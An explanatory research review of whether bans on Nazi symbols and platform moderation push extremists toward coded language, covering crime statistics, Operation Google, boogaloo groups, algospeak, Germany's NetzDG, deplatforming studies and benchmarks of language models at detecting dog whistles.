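The 2025 figure is about 83 recorded offences a day, so the ban has not moved all open use into code. Most of these offences may not involve committed neo-Nazis, since a drunken salute or a swastika scratched into a school desk can also count. The figures also cover symbols that are not Nazi ones. In November 2023 the interior ministry banned Hamas activities in Germany and listed the slogan "From the river to the sea" among the group's symbols, although courts have disagreed on whether using it is a crime. Police could therefore record offences in 2024 that they would not have recorded a year earlier.

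Propaganda offences rose by 57% between 2023 and 2024. *Bundesweite Fallzahlen 2024 Politisch motivierte Kriminalität*, the official fact sheet, cites elections and the Middle East conflict as major reasons for the high level of political crime overall. Election campaigns put up many street posters, which give vandals more places to draw swastikas. Some of those vandals may be opponents calling the candidate a Nazi.

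A change in reporting could also produce such an increase. Suppose police learned of 20% of offences in 2023. If the true number of offences stayed the same, they would only have to learn of about 31% in 2024 to record the whole rise. No one knows the real percentages, but greater public attention, easier online reporting or a specialised police unit could increase the share that reaches the police.

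Late reports change the figures as well. The German government told the Bundestag that, by the end of July 2025, police had registered 1,145 antisemitic offences for the first quarter of that year, including 307 propaganda offences. According to a later answer to the Bundestag, the count for the same quarter had risen to 1,406 by the end of March 2026, including 334 propaganda offences. Comparing an early count for one period with a late count for another may therefore suggest a trend that does not exist.

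A speaker in the Austrian Parliament said the country had a record 1,986 right-wing extremist acts in 2025. This figure is not comparable with the German ones because it includes acts that do not involve symbols. Austria also lowered the minimum sentence in 2024, which may have encouraged people to report offences if they thought convictions had become more likely.

Like the court records, these figures cannot measure displacement, because the count falls by the same amount whether people replace a swastika with a legal 88 or give up Nazi symbols altogether.

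### New laws in Australia, Canada and Switzerland

Researchers could learn more from a country that introduces a ban, because they can compare the same place before and after. Since January 2024, Australian federal law has banned the Nazi salute and public display of the Nazi swastika and the double Sig rune of the SS. In February 2025 parliament added a minimum sentence of a year in prison.

Australia's federal ban is difficult to study because it took effect three months after the Hamas attack on Israel of October 2023, when protests and antisemitic incidents were increasing. The separate law on hate groups, which prompted the National Socialist Network to disband, also makes it hard to attribute any later fall in the use of symbols to the symbol ban. Several states had also introduced their own bans before the federal one, but researchers could use the different starting dates to compare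 New South Wales and Victoria, which acted in 2022, with South Australia and Western Australia, which still had no such ban in 2023.

Canada's Combatting Hate Act (introduced as Bill C-9) is narrower. It targets people who wilfully promote hatred by publicly displaying a Nazi swastika, SS runes or the symbol of a listed terrorist group. Wilfully promoting hatred by other means was already a crime in Canada, so the new offence may add little legal risk. So even if a study found no change in behaviour there, a stricter ban could still have an effect.

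On 19 June 2026, the Swiss government proposed a ban on public displays of swastikas and Hitler salutes (SWI swissinfo.ch, *Nazi symbols should be banned in Switzerland, says government*, 2026). At the time, Swiss law allowed prosecution only if someone displayed Nazi symbols for propaganda purposes. The bill would cover all public display, including tattoos and online posts, with exceptions for education, science, culture and journalism (The Jewish Chronicle, *Switzerland brings forward new ban on Nazi symbols and gestures*, 2026). Offenders could be fined 200 francs (about $250).

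The worked example predicts that, with so small a penalty, committed users will mostly keep displaying open symbols unless being caught also means losing their job or reputation. If codes increased sharply anyway, the size of the fine would be an unlikely explanation, and researchers would have to look at publicity or the stigma that a new law creates.

No published study appears to have counted both open symbols and codes before and after any of these laws began. Arrest figures cannot replace those counts, because arrests for a new offence start at zero when the law takes effect and can only rise, even if the law works.

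### How to run the missing study

Switzerland is the best place for such a study if researchers start before the law takes effect. Its German-speaking cantons share a language with southern Germany and western Austria, so the same slogans and number codes work on both sides of the border. Researchers could already compare the two sides. If codes make up the same share of far-right symbols in Zurich as in Stuttgart, the German ban probably has little effect on how common the codes are.

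For the before-and-after comparison, researchers would need dated photographs from rallies, football matches and fixed walking routes, similar to the archive that Miller-Idriss used. The photographs should begin before the parliamentary debate attracts attention, since some people may change their behaviour before the law applies. The people who classify the photographs should not know their dates or locations. They should also look for signs that were not on any list at the start, or the study will miss any code that the ban creates.

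A comparison region is essential because codes may be spreading anyway. The following invented numbers, all per 1,000 people photographed, illustrate the problem.

| | Open symbols before | Open symbols after | Codes before | Codes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region with a new ban | 40 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| Region with no change in the law | 40 | 35 | 60 | 75 |

In the region with the ban, open symbols fall by 30 and codes rise by 30. In the other region, open symbols fall by 5 and codes rise by 15. If both regions would otherwise have followed the same trend, the ban removed 25 open symbols and added 15 codes. Codes therefore replaced 60% of the open symbols the ban removed, rather than the 100% implied by the first region's figures alone.

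The researchers would then have to find out who understands the codes. They could show the codes to sympathisers and members of the public, as Miller-Idriss did with T-shirts. If 60% of the intended audience understood a typical code and everyone understood the open symbols, the 15 additional codes would restore only 36% of the lost reach.

Photographs of public places would miss people who had moved their swastikas to private concerts or closed chat groups. Interviews with former members could help estimate how many had done so, especially if researchers recruited some of them before the ban and interviewed them again afterwards.

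## What happened when online platforms began removing extremist terms

Evidence from social media comes closer than evidence from the street to the missing before-and-after study, because posts are dated and researchers can search millions of them. Platforms also change their rules often, sometimes overnight. But researchers usually count online hate with software, which may miss a new code for the same reason a platform's filter does.

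### Operation Google

In September 2016 Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, announced Conversation AI, software meant to recognise abusive comments. Jigsaw's head said it was far more accurate than keyword filters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google subsidiary Jigsaw uses machine learning to fight online harassment* (2016). On 22 September a post on /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, called for "Operation Google". It asked users to replace a slur for Black people with "Google" and to call Jews "Skypes". Kantrowitz's *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* reported that other names followed, including "Yahoo" for Mexicans.

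At first the organisers did not want to keep the meaning secret. Couts reports in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google* that they hoped the software would learn to treat the company's name as a slur, so that Google would censor itself. Couts thought the plan would fail, partly because Google did not use the software in its search engine. But many people then used the words in earnest, including on Twitter. The code was partly meant to mock whoever made the rule, like the subtraction on the German students' T-shirts.

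The cause of this code is unusually clear because the call to use it was an explicit response to the announcement. The announcement alone was enough to prompt the code, since Jigsaw did not open its tool to outside developers until February 2017, five months later.

For *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of 4chan's Politically Incorrect Forum* (2016), Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues were already collecting every thread on the board when the campaign began. On the first day, "Google" appeared at more than five times its normal rate and "Skype" at almost twice. By 26 September the burst was over, although both words remained somewhat more common than before. The two slurs that the code was supposed to replace remained as common as ever, so the code added to open hate on the forum and displaced none of it. The theory of covert signals would predict this, since the board tolerated slurs and its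 users had nobody to hide from.

On Twitter, Hine and colleagues searched more than 60 million tweets for five hashtags that the call recommended. The most successful hashtag appeared in five of the 3.3 million tweets they had for 23 September. They concluded that the campaign succeeded mainly as propaganda, through press coverage. But counting hashtags misses people who used the code words without one.

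Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, searched Twitter for the known code words themselves. Starting on 23 September, they collected over a million tweets and kept about a quarter of a million unique ones in English. Hateful use peaked around 4 October, so the code lasted longer on Twitter than the four-day burst on the forum. They linked the peak to the second presidential debate, but that took place on 9 October; the debate on 4 October was between the vice-presidential candidates.

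The researchers then labelled 1,999 tweets by hand, 1,048 of them hateful, and trained a simple program to tell the two kinds apart. The program used only the words in each tweet, not their order. It was right 79% of the time, because the code disguised only the target and the rest of the tweet was often openly hateful. People who wrote "Skypes" for Jews tended to add far-right hashtags, the word "gas" or the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names.

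An accuracy of 79% would still be poor for a working filter. The program caught 83% of the hateful tweets but also flagged 25% of the harmless ones. Suppose that 100 out of every 10,000 tweets with the word "Skype" were hateful. The program would catch about 83 of those and wrongly flag about 2,500 others, so roughly 97% of its flags would be wrong. The code therefore made automated moderation harder, even though a person who read the whole tweet could usually understand it.

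A second paper, *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks* (Magu and Luo, 2018), examined whether one known code word could be used to find the rest. Magu and Luo started with 850 hateful tweets that contained "Skypes" and proceeded as if they knew no other code word. They looked for nouns that seemed out of place among the surrounding words and that appeared alongside other such nouns. The three likeliest candidates were "Google", "Skittle" and "Yahoo". By frequency alone, they ranked 10th, 23rd and 67th. The method missed three rarer terms because its language data did not include them.

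The method worked as well as it did because people used the code words together. In the earlier study, 9.6% of the hateful tweets contained both "Google" and "Skype". Magu and Luo suggest that users of a new code have a reason to do this, since followers might take a single odd word for a mistake. The habit made the code easier for allies to understand and for researchers to detect. In the worked example about penalties, this means r, the share of sympathisers who understand the code, and q, the code's risk of punishment, rise together.

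The code did not develop much further. When Magu and colleagues later checked the most frequent users, they found no new terms. Newspapers had printed the list by early October, and in Dunivin and Smaldino's model such exposure can lead people to replace their signals. These users seem instead to have lost interest or kept using the old words. The published counts stop in late 2016, so nobody knows how long people kept using the code.

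### The boogaloo movement on Facebook

Operation Google was a response to a filter that few people had yet encountered. In 2020, by contrast, Facebook removed groups belonging to the boogaloo movement. "Boogaloo" is American anti-government slang for a coming civil war. It comes from a joke about the title of a 1984 film sequel, *Breakin' 2: Electric Boogaloo*, so the name was already an in-joke before any platform acted against it.

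The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, identified 125 boogaloo groups on Facebook in April 2020. Some then replaced "boogaloo" and known variants such as "big igloo" in their names with terms like "[redacted]" or "liberty". On 30 June, after authorities charged a boogaloo supporter with murdering a law enforcement officer, Facebook banned what it called a violent network within the movement. Facebook's *Banning a Violent Network in the US* (2020) explains that the ban did not cover everyone who used the word. Facebook removed 220 Facebook accounts, 95 Instagram accounts, 28 pages and 106 groups, plus 400 groups and 100 pages that broke related rules, according to Roll Call's *Facebook bans, removes hundreds of far-right “boogaloo” groups* (2020).

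Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* counts 110 boogaloo groups created after the ban, 18 of them on the day it was announced. Some used the names of children's films or news organisations, and their administrators told members not to write "boogaloo" or its better-known substitutes. By 24 July the project knew of nearly 150 active groups, about 20% more than in April.

The count of groups is weak evidence that the removals failed completely. Facebook had just removed about four times as many groups as the watchdog had found in April, so neither of the watchdog's totals covered the whole movement. A new group may also have far fewer members than the one it replaces. Two of the renamed groups had passed 1,300 members by August, while others still had fewer than 1,000.

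ADL's *One Year After Facebook Takes Steps to Remove Boogaloo Content, Movement Resurfaces* (2021) calls the removals "largely effective" despite the disguises, and describes the remaining boogaloo content as a shadow of what had been there. One of the more active new communities had a private group of 304 members. Several pages had names so bland that visitors could recognise their purpose only from the posts, a serious drawback for a movement that had grown through a catchy word. Some people were still interested, though, and the Tech Transparency Project found new signs of activity after the FBI searched Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate in August 2022.

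The two organisations disagree less than it seems, because one counted groups within weeks of the ban, when committed members were rebuilding, and the other looked at size and activity a year later. As with renaming after legal bans, how quickly a new name appears is a poor indicator of how many people follow it.

Facebook's recommendations replaced some of the lost audience. Both organisations found that the company kept recommending boogaloo groups, including ones whose names concealed their purpose, after it had promised to stop. Users could therefore be shown a group they would not have known how to search for. Earlier users of codes had no recommendation system to help them. A platform undermines its ban on a word when its recommendation system spreads the substitutes.

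### Respelled tags and disguised videos

The largest early study of how language changed after moderation concerned eating disorders, not extremism. Instagram had blocked searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and attached warnings to others. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found 672 altered spellings of 17 restricted tags, about 40 per tag. The alterations became more complex over time. Communities that used the variants had 15–30% higher participation and support, and their content was more extreme, with more references to self-harm.

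These results don't establish that the restrictions made the problem worse. People who learn a new spelling to keep posting are likely to be more committed than those who stop, so the average participant would become more active even if the restrictions made no individual more active. The researchers also had no version of Instagram without restrictions for comparison. Their results are strong evidence that the coded forms appeared, but much weaker evidence about how many people the restrictions kept away.

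Respelling is a form of algospeak that is almost as easy to read as the original term. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes how, once platforms ban the respellings too, users turn to everyday words that a platform cannot block without also blocking innocent posts, and to images and songs. Newcomers have to learn what these mean, but recommendations can still bring the videos to vulnerable viewers. The paper cites an estimate that TikTok showed people with eating disorders over 4,000% more pro-eating disorder videos than it showed others.

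Many people who use algospeak have nothing harmful to hide. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators about why they changed words, such as writing "le$bean" for "lesbian". The creators tried to predict how the software would interpret a video, and chose spellings that their intended viewers would still find and understand. They saw the moderation as random, blind to context and biased against marginalised groups. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common the practice is, but they do show that false positives are one cause, which critics of symbol bans rarely mention. A filter that blocks ordinary conversation about sexuality gives thousands of harmless users a reason to invent spellings, and extremists' codes are then harder to notice among those spellings.

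In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, a more recent study from China, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined videos harmful to teenagers on the short-video platforms Douyin and Kwai, including sexualised images of minors, self-harm and dangerous stunts. They labelled 1,755 harmful videos by hand. In 11% of them the makers had disguised the content with euphemism, irony or a positive framing, and in 23% they had added irrelevant slogans, emojis or visual effects that could distract a classifier. The 11% is probably a minimum, because the annotators would not have labelled a video harmful if its disguise had fooled them.

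Zhou and colleagues report that disguised videos were more likely to survive their first month, while the platforms often removed undisguised ones. Their figures suggest that the advantage was modest, at least on Kwai, where 95.9% of all harmful videos found in December 2025 were still available a month later. If about two-thirds of those videos were undisguised, as in the labelled set, Kwai removed at most about 6% of the undisguised ones. On Douyin, where 83.3% of harmful videos survived, the same assumption gives a limit of about 25%. Most makers had little need to disguise their videos because the platforms left most undisguised ones up. Enforcement was also weak at the German school where students drew swastikas during lessons.

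Exposure fell sharply when enforcement became stricter, despite the disguises. After Chinese authorities began a nationwide crackdown in September 2025, the share of harmful videos recommended to two of the researchers' simulated teenage accounts fell from 14.6% and 12.9% in July to 2.9% and 3.1% in October. It was still below 4% in December.

Two accounts without a comparison country are a weak basis for a causal estimate. The researchers used a classifier to identify the harmful videos. In a test on 1,000 other videos, it wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones, so mistakes could account for much of the 3% that remained. The classifier could also have missed disguises that video makers adopted after the crackdown. This is less of a concern than it would be for a text filter, because a new euphemism does not change a video's pictures, which the classifier analysed along with its sound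 and words.

### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany provides a better comparison. The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) came into force in October 2017. It required platforms with more than two million users in Germany to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. The Act covered offences under section 86a, so private companies had to help enforce the symbol ban.

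*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared tweets by followers of the AfD with tweets by followers of the Austrian Freedom Party. The two groups share a language and many political concerns, but Austria had no equivalent of Germany's Act at the time. Events that affected both countries therefore could not explain a fall in hate in the German tweets relative to the Austrian ones. In tweets on migration and related topics, the measured intensity of hate fell by about 2 percentage points, or roughly 6–11% of its average level, depending on the measure. The number of hateful tweets fell by about 11%. Tweets on other subjects did not change, which suggests that the Act had not made German users politer in general.

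The real effect may have been larger. If Twitter's moderators applied what they learned from German complaints to all German-language tweets, hate would have fallen in Austria too, and the comparison would not count that decline.

*The German Far Right Online* (Matlach and Hammer, 2024) reports that independent research on the Act is scarce and that civil society organisations saw little effect on how common or visible hate speech was. These impressions don't contradict the estimate, because someone who receives nine hateful messages instead of ten will hardly notice the difference.

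### Audiences lost after deplatforming

Platforms can also ban an account or a whole community, which is called deplatforming. The choice of words then becomes irrelevant on that platform for as long as the ban holds. In 2015 Reddit banned two large communities, one devoted to hatred of Black people and the other to hatred of fat people. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) found that many of the communities' members left the site, and that those who stayed reduced their use of hate words by at least 80%.

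Banned influencers can take their audience to other platforms, so a good test of bans has to measure attention across the internet. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) does this for 165 bans of 101 influencers, using Google searches for their names and visits to their Wikipedia pages. A year after a ban, searches were an estimated 63% lower and page visits 43% lower than they would have been without it. These figures are averages, so a few of the banned influencers may be right when they claim, as they often do, to be more popular than ever.

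In late 2022, several technology companies tried to force the harassment forum Kiwi Farms offline. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that the forum returned within weeks, but with about half its former activity and traffic. About 87% of casual users left, compared with about half of the core members, so core members made up a larger share of those who stayed. The paper also cites earlier research in which deplatforming made hateful groups more extreme. This fits the earlier prediction that a group under pressure becomes smaller and more tightly knit.

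In *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) followed users from Twitter to Gettr, a less strictly moderated competitor. Users banned from Twitter were about five times as active on Gettr as those who could still use both platforms. This second group was more toxic on Twitter than on Gettr, because on Twitter they could find opponents to abuse. The team also warned that poorly regulated alternatives could endanger democracy, citing changes in the Gettr network before the attack on government buildings in Brasília in January 2023.

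German far-right users seem to have preferred Twitter to smaller platforms such as Gettr. Matlach and Hammer tracked links in posts by 849 accounts and found that links to Gettr dropped sharply in late 2022, just as Twitter relaxed its moderation under a new owner. Far-right accounts gained followers on Twitter in the same months. These users would have had less reason to return if codes and smaller platforms had fully replaced what they lost to moderation.

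The German far right's preferred refuge was Telegram, a messaging service that removed little content. Matlach and Hammer found messages there full of insider jargon for people who already shared far-right beliefs, and more moderately worded messages for the wider public. Since jargon was common even with few filters to evade, some of the coded language on stricter platforms may also come from habit and a sense of belonging, and would appear without any moderation.

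### What a toxicity score misses

The main objection to the Twitter results is that the measure of hate may miss coded hatred. Andres and Slivko used Perspective, the tool that grew out of Jigsaw's Conversation AI, which had provoked Operation Google. Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. If someone replaces a slur with a company name, the score may drop although the hatred is the same. Part of a fall in measured toxicity after a law could therefore be displacement into coded terms, which the law's critics would say they predicted.

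A small shift to coded language would be enough to produce a fall similar to the one the German study found, even if the number of hateful tweets stayed the same. Suppose people post 1,000 hateful tweets a day, 100 of them coded, and a tool detects 90% of open hate but only 20% of coded hate. The tool would detect 830 hateful tweets. If the number of coded tweets rose to about 219 and the total stayed at 1,000, it would detect 747, or 10% fewer.

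The problem affects much of the research on moderation. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call Perspective API the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in several fields. It will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers will need another tool. Current language models read context far better than Perspective does, but that does not establish how well they recognise new extremist codes.

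A hate-speech detector becomes less accurate over time if it isn't updated. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) explain in *HALTT* that everyday words such as "snowflake" take on a hateful or insulting meaning while keeping the ordinary one. They cite a study in which detectors lost more than 10–15% on a standard measure of accuracy when the test posts came from a much later period than the training data. A researcher who scores five years of tweets with one tool may therefore mistake the tool's loss of accuracy for a decline in hate speech. A comparison group such as the Austrian one corrects for this if the language changes equally fast in both countries, but not if the law itself makes Germans invent codes faster.

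Researchers can avoid this difficulty by counting a group's own vocabulary without judging whether it is hateful. Trujillo and Rosenblatt (2021) did this for 15 banned Reddit communities in *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*. They identified words that were unusually common in each community, which can include its codes and in-jokes, and checked whether members still used them elsewhere on the site after the ban. The most active members tended to post less overall, while ordinary members often kept posting but used less of the group's language. Communities organised around white supremacy and fascism were among the most affected, and those devoted to dark humour were among the least.

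So existing codes declined along with open slurs, at least on Reddit. This method would miss codes that members invented after a ban, because it starts from the old vocabulary. But a whole new vocabulary takes time to spread, and the ban had just removed the place where members would have learned it. The audience studies avoid the problem more completely because they count searches for an influencer's name and visits to a forum, which do not depend on how toxic anyone's words are.

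Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, studied attacks on refugees before and after Germany's Network Enforcement Act. They compared towns with different numbers of far-right Facebook users per head, reasoning that moderation should matter most where more people had been seeing the material. Attacks fell by about 1% more for each additional standard deviation (a typical distance from the average town) of far-right Facebook use. They also found that tweets by far-right users became less toxic.

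Records of assaults and arson attacks don't depend on the words the attacker used online. If people had only replaced slurs with codes that worked equally well, their posts would have scored lower, but we would not expect attacks to fall. A real drop in attacks therefore means that removal took away something the codes did not restore, though some people may still have switched to code.

The estimate is also valid only if attacks in towns with many far-right users and towns with fewer would have followed similar trends without the law. Attacks on refugees in Germany were already declining from a peak in 2015 and 2016, and towns with many far-right users may have started with more attacks and so had further to fall. An effect of 1% per standard deviation is also small compared with year-to-year changes, and the result comes from one law in one country, so it may not apply elsewhere.

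The researchers found no sign that the law changed attitudes towards refugees. They think it reduced attacks by making it harder for people to coordinate. That would explain how the same hostility could lead to less violence, since people organising a group attack have to find one another and agree on what to do, which is harder when many of them never see the messages or don't understand them.

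## Tests of whether language models recognise coded extremist language

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) measured how much coded terms lower toxicity scores. They took 237 hateful sentence templates and named the target group in each with a standard label, a slur or a dog whistle. They then scored the 7,665 resulting sentences with Perspective, the tool used in the German Twitter study. Sentences with dog whistles scored much lower on average than those with standard labels or slurs, even though the templates were the same.

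Perspective is a fairly small program that learned from comments people had rated. A large language model has a better chance of recognising a code because its training data contain far more text, including articles that explain codes. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early general-purpose model from OpenAI, on their glossary of 340 mostly American dog whistles. They asked about each term in twelve differently worded prompts. GPT-3 gave the correct hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt neither defined "dog whistle" nor hinted at a secret meaning, and in 54.3% when the prompt did both.

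GPT-3 explained about 80% of the terms correctly at least once, but it often did so only when the question pointed toward the coded meaning. It was right in 56% of its answers about terms from formal politics but only 29% of those about online slang. This is likely partly because journalists and scholars have explained politicians' phrases for decades, which gives a model more explanations to learn from than it has for newer slang.

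A reader who knows a term's coded meaning must still work out whether a particular sentence uses it. "Soy" usually refers to a bean, but it can be an insult for men whom the speaker considers liberal and effeminate. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, searched Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress for the glossary's terms and found about seven million passages. They then used language models to separate coded from ordinary uses, which produced a collection of 16,550 coded examples. The collection leaves out coded uses that the models missed, so a filter that does well on it may do worse on real posts.

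The same team gave 100 sentences, half of them containing a dog whistle, to four models and 62 paid online workers. The workers correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The best model, Google's Gemini, reached 87% after seeing a few examples. The workers did even worse at identifying a term's meaning, although they could choose from a list. By 2024, some models recognised American dog whistles better than ordinary people did. Committed followers or specialist police officers would presumably have done better than these workers, who were outsiders.

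Codes that no glossary lists are much harder to find. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested how well several methods, given a fifth of the known dog whistles, could find the rest in large collections of posts. Earlier methods, including the word-association technique that Magu and Luo applied to Operation Google, mostly scored in the low single digits out of 100. The team's own system, which used language models, scored higher but did poorly on recent terms.

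On seven million tweets, one version of that system found 60% of the remaining dog whistles, but fewer than one in a hundred of its suggestions matched the glossary. The second figure somewhat understates the system's accuracy, because a new dog whistle would be missing from the glossary and count as a mistake. Even so, a moderator would have to search a very long list to find a few useful entries.

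### The vocabulary of two extremist forums

Glossaries mostly contain codes that outsiders have already noticed. In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) instead studied what extremists write to one another, using 19.4 million public posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates and often blame women for it. A statistical method picked out 3,050 words from each forum that seemed characteristic of its members. For each forum, a sociologist who specialised in the group then kept only the words that would make a reader more likely to think the writer belonged to it. This left 399 in-group words for Stormfront and 1,401 for Incels.

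Seven language models then had to make the same decision. The researchers scored them with F1, a standard measure that combines precision, the share of a model's positive labels that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is weighted towards the lower of precision and recall. A model that finds 90% of the in-group words (90% recall) but is wrong in half of its positive labels (50% precision) has an F1 of 64%, the same as a model with 64% precision and 64% recall.

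The best model, Meta's Llama 3.3, reached F1 scores of 64.4% on Stormfront and 80.0% on Incels. F1 depends partly on how common the true cases are, so the higher Incels score doesn't necessarily mean that incel vocabulary is much easier to recognise. A program that labelled every word as in-group language would score 63% on Incels, where almost half the words qualify, and only 23% on Stormfront, where 13% do. Llama beat that baseline by about 41 points on Stormfront and 17 on Incels.

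Incel slang also reuses a few word parts, such as the ending "-cel", which make a word easy to spot even if its meaning is obscure. Without the words that contain the most common parts, the best score on Incels fell to 71.0%.

Full instructions, which named the forum and its ideology and gave examples, raised F1 by about ten points compared with a bare definition of in-group language. Adding posts that contained the word made most models find more of the true cases but also raise more false alarms. De Kock and colleagues suspect that the models became more likely to answer yes because the prompt identified the posts as coming from an extremist forum.

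Example posts helped much more when the task was to explain a word. Llama 3.3 wrote definitions of 300 in-group words from each forum, and the experts checked them. The model defined 44.7% of the incel terms correctly when given only the word and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when given full instructions and ten example posts.

For Stormfront, one post improved the figure a lot, but ten posts improved it only slightly more, to 73.5%. Stormfront's members rely more on acronyms and symbols, which readers often cannot work out from the surrounding words, such as the Ku Klux Klan's KLASP ("Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle"). Context can also mislead. All ten posts for "apache", which is part of a transphobic meme, happened to be about real helicopters.

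These results suggest that where a filter is used matters as much as which model it uses. An input filter that receives one short request is closer to the first condition, in which fewer than half the incel definitions were right, while a social network that can look up how an account and its contacts have used a word is closer to the second. Like the far-right jargon on Telegram, incel language serves more to signal membership than to hide its meaning, according to de Kock and colleagues.

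The models date from 2024, and only one expert labelled each forum's words. Current models may well do better, but no published study appears to have repeated the forum tests with them.

### Tests on newer models

The closest available test covers coded language unrelated to extremism. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, many of which disguised sensitive words. Two people had labelled every post, and 45% contained a coded expression. The models had to decide whether each post was coded and identify the exact words.

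The models scored between 77% and 82% on the first task with a general prompt, and between 82% and 84% with a prompt that described the ways people encode meaning. These scores are the average of the F1 for coded posts and the F1 for uncoded ones. Two older kinds of program were trained on labelled posts and then tested on unfamiliar terms, and the better one scored 68%. *Cracking the Code* (2025) reports a similar benefit from telling models about types of coding, for indirect hate speech in Chinese and English.

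The models were less successful at locating the code, finding only 59% to 66% of the coded expressions even with the detailed prompt. If a model recognised that a post contained code but could not locate it, a platform could still send the post to a human moderator, but it could not automatically add the expression to a list and search for it elsewhere.

Another test used Chinese restaurant and hotel reviews whose writers hid complaints behind puns and odd spellings. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) reports F1 scores of 74% to 78% for three recent models. The reviewers mostly wanted other Chinese speakers, but not the business owner, to understand them, which makes their reviews more like dog whistles than algospeak. But they did not risk prison, as people who use banned extremist symbols can, and the codes of a small extremist group may be much more obscure.

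Tests closer to extremism have tended to use older models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on sorting thousands of short reports of antisemitic incidents by type. Definitions in the prompt helped most with incidents involving rhetoric, such as old antisemitic tropes, while worked examples helped most with acts such as assault. The models still had a limited grasp of antisemitic symbolism. A report usually describes what happened in plain words, so a model that misses the symbolism there would probably have at least as much trouble with the original slogan or drawing.

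### What a disguise costs its author

The worked example about penalties treated a code's legibility and its risk of detection as independent. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured how the two vary together. They wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each in seven ways, with five degrees of alteration for each way, producing 700 versions. Seven language models then judged whether a sentence contained misinformation and, in a separate task, tried to recover the original words. The second task stood in for a human reader's understanding.

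For each kind of alteration, the researchers estimated how many changed words it took to halve performance on each task. The clearest result was for code words, which are unrelated words that replace the originals. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, comprehension fell below half at 0.85 code words, so a single one was enough. Detection fell below half only at about 2.7, and an appendix puts the detection figure at 3.7. In the appendix figures, comprehension failed before detection in all seven models.

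In the penalty example, a code was worthwhile only if it reduced the speaker's risk by a larger proportion than it reduced the audience. With one code word, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original in only 40% of cases, but the researchers' fitted curve for its detection results implies that it still flagged more than 90% of the sentences. A speaker using such a code would lose most readers and gain almost no protection.

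By contrast, the models could still recover the words in familiar misspellings, but they also still flagged most of the sentences, because so many people use the same substitutions. Other alterations fell between these extremes, and with some of them, some models could still recover the words after they had stopped flagging the sentences. The experiment supports the claim that comprehension and detection usually decline together as a message moves further from plain language, but it therefore does not establish that every disguise reduces comprehension more than detection.

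The exact thresholds may not apply to extremist codes. The sentences concerned one medical topic in one language, and no human readers took part. A model also had to reproduce the original wording almost exactly to count as having understood a sentence, whereas a person can get the gist without doing so.

Detection may also have been less robust than it looks. If an unrelated word replaces "oxygen" in the false claim that masks deprive the brain of oxygen, the new sentence is probably false too, so a model could flag it as misinformation without understanding the code. Disguised praise for a banned organisation would lack this clue, because it may read as an ordinary sentence.

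The result also depends on shared knowledge. Fillies and colleagues point out that people who have used a code together for months can understand messages that baffle everyone else. The models had no such history with these code words, so they were more like newcomers than members. The experiment is therefore more relevant to recruitment than to communication within an established group, and its result agrees with the prediction that codes reduce recruitment.

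Coded words that mislead outsiders can also get past a filter. *ToxiFrench* (2025) gives the example of French online circles that write "Suédois" (Swedes) for people of North African or Middle Eastern origin. GPT-4o-mini classed a sarcastic remark about the cost of "teachers and Swedes" as an ordinary price comparison. A human annotator unfamiliar with the code would probably have made the same mistake. Such a word evades the filter only until the model can recognise its coded meaning.

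### Extremist text in training data

Whether a model learns a code depends partly on what its developers remove from its initial training data. They commonly filter out toxic text so that the model will not produce it. De Kock and colleagues warn that this can also leave the model ill-equipped to recognise extremist language, which is a problem if a platform uses the model to moderate content.

Their own experiments offer some support for the warning. They took a smaller model that had already learned from social media posts and trained it further on posts from the two forums. It then scored up to 5.2 points higher at judging how radical an English text was, rising from 56.9% to 62.1%, even though the test texts mostly came from jihadists and the alt-right, a loose far-right movement that grew up online. But the experiments didn't test the effect of removing extremist text from a model's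 original training data. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with that text and one without it.

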